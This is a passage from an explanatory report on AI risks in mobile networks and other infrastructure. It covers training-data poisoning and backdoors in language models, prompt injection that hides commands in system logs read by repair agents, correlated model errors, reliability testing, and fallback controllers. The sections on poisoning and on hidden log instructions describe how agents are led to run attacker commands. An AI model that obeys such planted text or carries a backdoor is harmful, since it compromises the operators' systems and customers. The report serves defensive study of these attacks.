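It is less clear what this means for a mobile network. Gibberish is easy to notice, and a subtle change to a network setting might be harder to teach. However, Souly and colleagues got similar results when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they used fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose, to teach one to obey harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test models larger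 than 13 billion parameters or models that manage networks.

One defence against poisoning is to split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can then directly affect only the model trained on it. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, measured how much energy this defence uses, but they tested it on a standard set of 60,000 small images instead of network data.

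With 15 models, accuracy stayed at about 80%. The attacker's intended errors occurred less than 1% of the time when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but 28% of the time when 40% was poisoned. More models gave better protection but lower accuracy, because each had less data to learn from. With 500 models, accuracy was only about 50%, and the process used over 10% more energy than with 15. Every model also has to run before the vote, and Losada and colleagues did not test whether this would be fast enough for O-RAN.

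If the 250 poisoned documents were divided among 15 language models, each would be trained on about 17, far fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed in the tests by Souly and colleagues. But each model would also be trained on only a fifteenth of the text. Voting is also difficult with free text, because 15 language models will seldom write the same answer. It suits an application that chooses from a fixed list of actions.

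### Hidden instructions to an agent

Prompt injection works on AI agents because an agent may follow instructions in text that it should only analyse. An application that reads only numbers can't be attacked this way because it can't receive written instructions.

*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) argues that AI agents should manage future mobile networks, but warns that system logs, other vendors' software and data from phones could carry hidden instructions. If one agent has access to several parts of the network, a successful attack could spread from one to another. The paper concedes that the approach will remain too vulnerable for real use without much stronger safeguards.

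The best figures come from cloud computing, where *LogJack* (2026) tested agents that read a system's logs to diagnose and repair faults. Software often logs the user input that caused an error, so an attacker who can use a public service may be able to put text in the logs that the agent reads without breaking into the system.

Llama 3.3 70B carried out the hidden commands exactly as written in 86.2% of trials in the test's active mode. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 80% and 91%. This result covers only one older, openly available model and the attacks in this benchmark, so it isn't an estimate for agents in general. It also doesn't show how a telecom agent would behave, though such an agent would read similar logs.

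The operator might see an ordinary error message followed by a repair. The access system would accept the agent's commands as authorized, as it would those of an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions.

Cleaning the text before the agent reads it can help. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which planted log data led agents to compromise the systems they managed. A filter that took account of the data's structure blocked these attacks without reducing normal performance, though attackers who know about a filter may find a way around it.

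Another approach is to limit what the agent can do. *Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (2026) argues that a language model should not change network settings directly, because it may choose unsafe or impossible ones. The system it proposes can only choose from a catalogue of actions that engineers have validated. An agent restricted in this way could not invent a destructive command, but it also could not make a useful repair outside the catalogue. An attacker might still persuade it to choose a valid action at a bad time, such as switching off a cell during a busy evening.

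### Comparison with false route announcements

Older attacks on telecom networks often misuse the rules machines use to communicate. On the internet, for example, each network announces which addresses it can reach, and other networks pass these announcements on. A network can falsely announce addresses that belong to another.

Suppose a company announces a block of 1,024 addresses and an attacker announces 256 of them. Routers normally follow the more specific announcement, so even routers that are working correctly send traffic for those 256 addresses to the attacker.

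A false routing announcement has to reach other networks to have any effect, so it appears in their routing tables along with the identity of the network that supposedly made it. Investigators can compare it with records of who owns the addresses. Owners can publish signed statements of which networks may announce their addresses, and routers can check announcements against these statements and reject any that contradict them. This doesn't stop every routing attack, because an attacker may forge part of the path.

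Attacks on learned components leave evidence too, but it may be harder to find or recognise:

| Attack | Where evidence may remain | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| False route announcement | Routing tables in many networks | A record of who may announce the addresses |
| Altered inputs | The shared database and its access logs | The original measurements, for comparison |
| Poisoned training data | The training data, which the vendor may hold | Access to the data, or knowledge of the trigger |
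| Hidden instructions | The log or message that the agent read | The full text and a record of the agent's actions |

Hidden instructions are probably the easiest of the three AI attacks to prove afterwards, because a person can read them. But storing everything an agent reads is expensive in a large system. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keeping identifiers and digital fingerprints with pointers to the full content. A fingerprint can prove that a stored text has not changed, but a deleted text can't be recovered from it.

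Altered measurements are harder to interpret because there is no record of the correct signal strength for a particular street at 6 p.m., and a sudden change might come from a lorry parked in front of an antenna. If the operator keeps a second copy that applications cannot change, investigators can at least tell whether somebody altered the first.

### What attackers have done to live networks

None of these experiments attacked a network that was serving customers. The test of the jamming classifier was the most realistic of the three attacks on AI, because the classifier ran on real radio equipment in a laboratory. The power-saving application ran in an emulator, the O-RAN backdoors were tested on recordings, and the work on poisoned documents and hidden instructions did not involve mobile networks.

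Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that AI security research often assumes controlled tests and models that defenders can inspect. Infrastructure operators, however, must keep their systems running, have little time for testing and often use products they can't inspect. These conditions make several of the defences harder to apply. Attackers may also face difficulties, because a pattern prepared for one version of an application may work less well after an update.

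The incidents at real operators that Gajjar and colleagues cite are more conventional, and nothing in their account suggests that anyone misled a machine-learning component. Malware at SK Telecom in South Korea led to a leak of 26.96 million user records. Intruders at the Japanese company NTT Com accessed information about nearly 18,000 organisations. A configuration mistake at Virgin Media O2 in Britain exposed the locations of customers' devices.

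The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that mobile networks are safe from attacks on AI. Losada and colleagues describe O-RAN as still incomplete, so attackers may have had few suitable targets. An operator might also mistake a successful attack for a badly tuned application.

For now, attackers often have easier options than attacking AI. According to Gajjar and colleagues, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in 2025 that basic flaws such as default passwords cause a large share of telecom breaches. These flaws could also enable attacks on AI. An attacker who uses a default password to get into a measurement database may be able to alter the data that the applications read.

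## Redundancy, testing and fallback for learned components

Even after an operator changes every default password, faulty chips, unfamiliar weather or an attacker who finds another way in will still cause some wrong outputs. The operator must also keep those outputs from doing harm. With ordinary machinery, engineers often install several units and follow the majority, but this works much less well when all the units contain the same trained model.

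### Why copies of a model protect so little

Suppose three units each fail on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is any occasion on which the system has to act. If they fail independently, a two-of-three vote goes wrong only when at least two fail on the same demand. With *p* = 0.001, the chance of this is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

or about 3 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures come from something that affects all three, such as a defect in shared software. These common-cause failures alone defeat the vote 100 times in a million, and coincidences among the other failures add about two more.

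| Share of failures common to all units | Failures per million demands, one unit | Two-of-three vote | Three-of-five vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 102 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Using five units almost eliminates system failures caused by independent faults happening at the same time, but it does not reduce failures that all the units share. If a tenth of a single unit's failures are common to all units, no number of units can cut failures by more than a factor of ten.

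Running three copies of a model on the same inputs and comparing their outputs by vote does not protect against the model's own mistakes. If one copy's demand forecast is too low because the training data included no weather that cold, the other two will be too low by the same amount. Voting still protects against a faulty processor if the copies run on different chips. Three matching forecasts may look more trustworthy than one, but the second and third add no information about whether the model is right.

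Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same question differently each time. Taking the majority of several answers corrects occasional errors, but it makes a wrong answer more likely when the model usually gets the question wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of three attempts is correct 65% of the time. If it is correct only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 35% of the time.

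### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Separate teams could write programs for the same task, in the hope that they would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million test cases.

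Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Having the programs written at different universities did not prevent them from failing on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program also failed all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

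The published counts also allow an estimate of how much voting would have helped. An average program failed on 702 tests in a million. In an average group of three, at least two programs failed together on about 37, compared with about one if failures had been independent. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of roughly 19, instead of the 640 expected with independent failures. This estimate counts every joint failure against the vote, although two programs that gave different wrong answers would at least leave the voter without a majority. Eight of the programs each failed fewer than 37 times on their own, but identifying them required the million tests.

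Some parts of the task were harder than others. A program can decide whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. The specification was clear, so improving it would not have prevented this mistake.

Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs and does not make the method useless. Their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced one also made mistakes that others shared. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of these critics had described their work inaccurately.

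### Errors that different AI models share

AI models from different companies have more in common than the students did, because their makers train them on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, where questions usually had more options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

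Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. This is a problem for operators, who would want to pair the best models from two companies. Company names are also a poor guide to whether models will make different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

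Some of this agreement between models may come from faulty test questions. If the official answer is wrong, two good models will agree on the right one and both be marked wrong. This would affect accurate models most, since faulty questions make up more of their apparent errors.

The rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong does not show how often they are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both. It takes the questions that at least one model got wrong and calculates the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get ten questions wrong, including six that both get wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to four of those six. The models agree on 67% of the questions that both got wrong (4 of 6). But at least one model was wrong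 on 14 questions, so the combined measure is 29% (4 of 14). On the other ten questions their answers differ, so a person comparing them would see that at least one was wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since weaker models had as many votes as the best one. But 15 models with independent errors, each right 70% of the time, would reach about 95% by majority vote, so shared errors must have lowered the vote's accuracy considerably unless most of the models were quite poor.

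A model's confidence may not identify these shared errors either. In a test of 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models often gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. All four models missed six of the questions. The sample is too small to show how common such errors are.

These measurements come from exam questions, so the percentages don't apply to forecasts or control systems, but the mechanism probably does. If two companies train demand forecasts on the same ten mild winters, both forecasts are likely to be too low in a severe one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such components.

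A second component helps an operator more if it works differently from the first. For example, a learned demand forecast could run beside a simple formula that adjusts last week's demand for temperature. The formula would usually be less accurate, so it should not be given equal weight, but a large gap between the two forecasts would be a reason to investigate. According to Knight and Leveson, the Airbus A310 similarly used two programs for the flaps and slats on its wings. When the programs disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself and the crew used backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red. Both arrangements can catch any error that the two programs do not share, without identifying which program is right, but both need a safe fallback for when the programs disagree.

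### How much testing can prove

Instead of adding components, an operator could test one model until its reliability was beyond doubt. If the model fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, this chance has to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

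| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | About 340 years |

If one test fails, the number of tests required rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. Each of the students' programs had passed 200 acceptance tests, which could show only that it failed less than about 1.5% of the time. The worst program, which failed almost 1% of the later tests, had a 14% chance of passing all 200.

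Running two models side by side doesn't reduce the testing required. Testing each one 3,000 times supports a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands for each. Multiplying these rates gives one in a million for both failing together, but only if they fail independently. Checking that figure directly would take 3 million tests of the pair. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written at NASA long before current AI, argues that statistical testing cannot establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, whether there is one version or several.

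The calculation also assumes that tests resemble real use. If emergencies make up 1% of demands, a run of 3,000 random tests includes about 30 emergencies, and passing all 30 shows only that the model fails in fewer than about 10% of emergencies. Hourly tests during one heatwave provide even less evidence because they are nearly the same test repeated. Engineers can simulate more emergencies, but the result then depends on how well the simulator imitates emergencies that may never have happened.

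Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim is valid only for stated operating conditions, and that evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. If an operator retrains a model every month and uses it once an hour, each version handles about 720 demands before the next replaces it. Even a month without failures would show only that the version fails less than about once in 240 demands. Yet CISA and its partners rightly advise operators to keep updating their models with new data, since a model that nobody updates will drift. Evidence from the old version is still useful if the change was small, but how useful is a matter of judgement.

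So testing is better at finding faults than at proving that few remain. The joint guidance recommends starting with simple tests, then running realistic ones with actual hardware on equipment that serves no customers, and only then running trials in live operation. This order limits the harm from faults that the tests reveal, much as staged release does for new data files.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

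The Simplex design avoids having to prove that the learned component is reliable. It has three parts:

- A learned controller runs the process most of the time, because it performs better.
- A simple controller stands ready. Engineers have proved that it can keep the process within its limits from any state in a certain safe region.
- A monitor regularly predicts whether the process could leave that region before the next check. If so, the simple controller takes over while it can still cope.

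In a hypothetical example, a water company keeps at least 200 cubic metres in a tank for firefighting. Customers never use more than 300 cubic metres an hour. The pumps deliver 360 cubic metres an hour at full power but take 20 minutes to start, and the engineers cautiously assume the pumps deliver nothing until then.

The simple controller turns the pumps on at once and runs them at full power. While they start, customers can take at most 100 cubic metres, and afterwards the pumps deliver more than customers can use. The simple controller therefore works from any level of 300 or more, which is the lower edge of the safe region. (A similar rule at the top prevents overflow.)

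The monitor checks the level every ten minutes, and customers can use at most 50 cubic metres between checks. The simple controller therefore has to take over whenever the level is below 350 cubic metres, because the level could fall below 300 before the next check.

One afternoon the learned controller leaves the pumps off until 7 p.m., when electricity gets cheaper. It forecasts demand of 60 cubic metres an hour, but customers are using 240.

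| Time | Water in the tank (m³) | Lowest possible level at the next check (m³) | Controller for the next ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 p.m. | 430 | 380 | Learned |
| 5:10 p.m. | 390 | 340 | Learned |
| 5:20 p.m. | 350 | 300 | Learned |
| 5:30 p.m. | 310 | 260 | Simple |

At 5:30 p.m. the simple controller starts the pumps. They reach full power at 5:50, when the tank holds 230 cubic metres, and the volume then rises by 120 cubic metres an hour. The learned controller would have emptied the tank shortly before 6:50. To avoid switching back and forth, the company could wait until the tank holds, say, 600 cubic metres before giving control back to the learned controller.

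The proof does not depend on the learned controller. The tank would not fall below 200 even if the company retrained the controller every week, or if a faulty chip or an attacker made it choose the worst possible action. A limit on individual commands would not guarantee this, because "leave the pumps off for ten minutes" is a normal command that became dangerous only at a certain water level.

The learned controller loses some efficiency because it can't use the water below 350 cubic metres, even on evenings when it correctly predicts low demand. If the monitor checked every minute instead of every ten, that threshold would fall to 305 cubic metres and the controller would regain some of the lost efficiency.

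The guarantee depends on the customers, the pumps and the level sensor behaving as the engineers assumed. These assumptions are much easier to test than a neural network, but they can still be wrong.

### When the monitor misjudges

If a main bursts and the tank loses 500 cubic metres an hour, the proof no longer applies. If the level sensor sticks at 430, the monitor will never switch to the backup. The same sensor fault could also mislead the learned controller, and would then defeat both the main component and its backup. This is another shared failure, but here engineers can see what the parts have in common.

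A partial remedy is a second sensor of a different kind, such as a float that starts the pumps directly when the water gets low. CISA and its partners similarly suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and what they can see or hear. Engineers can also assume a higher maximum demand, though this leaves more water unused.

A monitor may switch to the simple controller when there is no danger, but this does little harm if that controller is safe. If unnecessary switches took up two hours a week, the learned controller would still run about 99% of the time. False switches are easier to tolerate than the false alarms that staff learn to ignore, because the monitor switches without needing anyone's attention.

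The objection is much stronger for a driverless car. A tank's safety depends largely on one number, but a car's monitor may have to recognise a child behind a parked van. The monitor would then probably need its own learned component, which may miss the same hazards as the one it supervises. A simpler monitor could brake for anything within stopping distance, but it would also brake for a drifting plastic bag, and sudden braking has its own dangers. For such systems, the design can protect against some hazards, but engineers cannot prove that it protects against all of them.

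### When skills and equipment decay

People who serve as the fallback gradually lose the skills they need to take over. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes that governments and employers pay to preserve those skills. The programme would include training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, written procedures, and a pool of people who periodically renew their certificates and take part in drills.

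The supporting example is COBOL, an old programming language that many US government systems still used when the pandemic began, although few young programmers had learned it. As millions lost their jobs, states called retired programmers back to keep unemployment benefits running. This is good evidence that a service can outlast the supply of people who understand it, but it doesn't test whether a reserve would work. RAND concedes that such a reserve is inefficient until it is needed, and argues that markets are therefore unlikely to provide enough of it.

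A simple automatic controller removes the risk that a person will forget the task, but it can become outdated. If the water company buys pumps that take 40 minutes to start and nobody updates the calculation, the safe region will be wrong.

Standby equipment can also break without anyone noticing. If a backup pump develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and staff test it once a year, the average fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the pump will be out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%. The company could do even better by letting the simple controller run the tank for one ordinary day each month, which tests the pumps, the switch and the staff together.

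### When no stopped state is safe

A red signal is a good fallback for a train that can wait, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, and neither can a power grid, because customers keep using electricity. Even where one machine can stop safely, a whole fleet may not be able to, as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco showed.

In such cases the fallback has to continue the service in a simpler form. The water company's simple controller, for example, keeps the tank filled and gives up only the savings on electricity. A grid operator can prepare a list of customers to disconnect first, since cutting off some customers is less harmful than a general blackout. Deciding which parts of a service to keep is partly political, so it is better to do it before an emergency.

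How quickly a controller must act also limits who can take over from it. Sharma and Pursiainen accept fully automatic control for tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow, if the system's design and safeguards ensure safety. They want a person to approve each action when restoring service after a failure, because a mistake may cause great harm and there is more time. This implies that the fallback for the fastest controllers has to be another machine.

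Some services may have no acceptable fallback, such as one in which a learned controller runs a process too complicated for any simple controller or crew. The joint guidance tells operators to consider whether established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI, and this seems to be the best answer to the problem.

### What the rules ask for

The joint guidance of December 2025 comes closest to the Simplex design. CISA and its partners ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls too low. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators should add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident plans. They should also ask vendors for a way to switch AI features off.

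The guidance leaves each operator to set the actual thresholds. This is understandable, since a safe level for a dam is irrelevant to a railway, but setting them is the hardest part of the work. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial control, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for plants.

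The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a "safety component" of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, this means a component whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure. Such systems must meet requirements for robustness, documentation, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Competent people must be able to oversee them, and where appropriate the systems must have built-in limits that the AI cannot override. The Act does not forbid fully automatic operation.

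A learned controller that can open circuit breakers would probably belong in this category. A forecast used only to help a utility buy electricity might not, even though a bad forecast can contribute to a shortage. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for this category to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

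According to Sharma and Pursiainen, two technical documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are more specific than the Act, but they are voluntary. One discusses placing non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls, as the Simplex design does. The other covers how to transfer control and how to verify that people can still take it.

In their Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues make recommendations to US federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They argue that the current boom in AI investment can cover the cost of the safeguards they propose.

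| | Is it binding? | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, December 2025 | No. "All actions taken under this document are voluntary" | It applies long-standing engineering practice, but does not measure the effect on AI failures |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure category | Yes, but the duties start in December 2027 | None yet, because the duties have not begun |
| ISO technical documents | No | Sharma and Pursiainen describe their content, not their results |
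| Carnegie recommendations | No | They draw on experience with earlier technologies, so the support is by analogy |

It would be difficult to measure the effect of any of these at present. RAND Europe finds no widely adopted way to assess how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure. The framework it is developing would record how much an operator relies on AI, what could make that reliance fragile, and how mature the safeguards are. Pan and colleagues point out that accident reports can identify causes, but can't establish failure rates unless somebody also records how much the systems were used.

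Drills could provide some of the missing numbers. If a fallback works in all 59 of 59 realistic drills, the operator can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time. At one drill a month this takes almost five years, but a dozen similar plants could do it in five months if they pooled all their results, including any failures.
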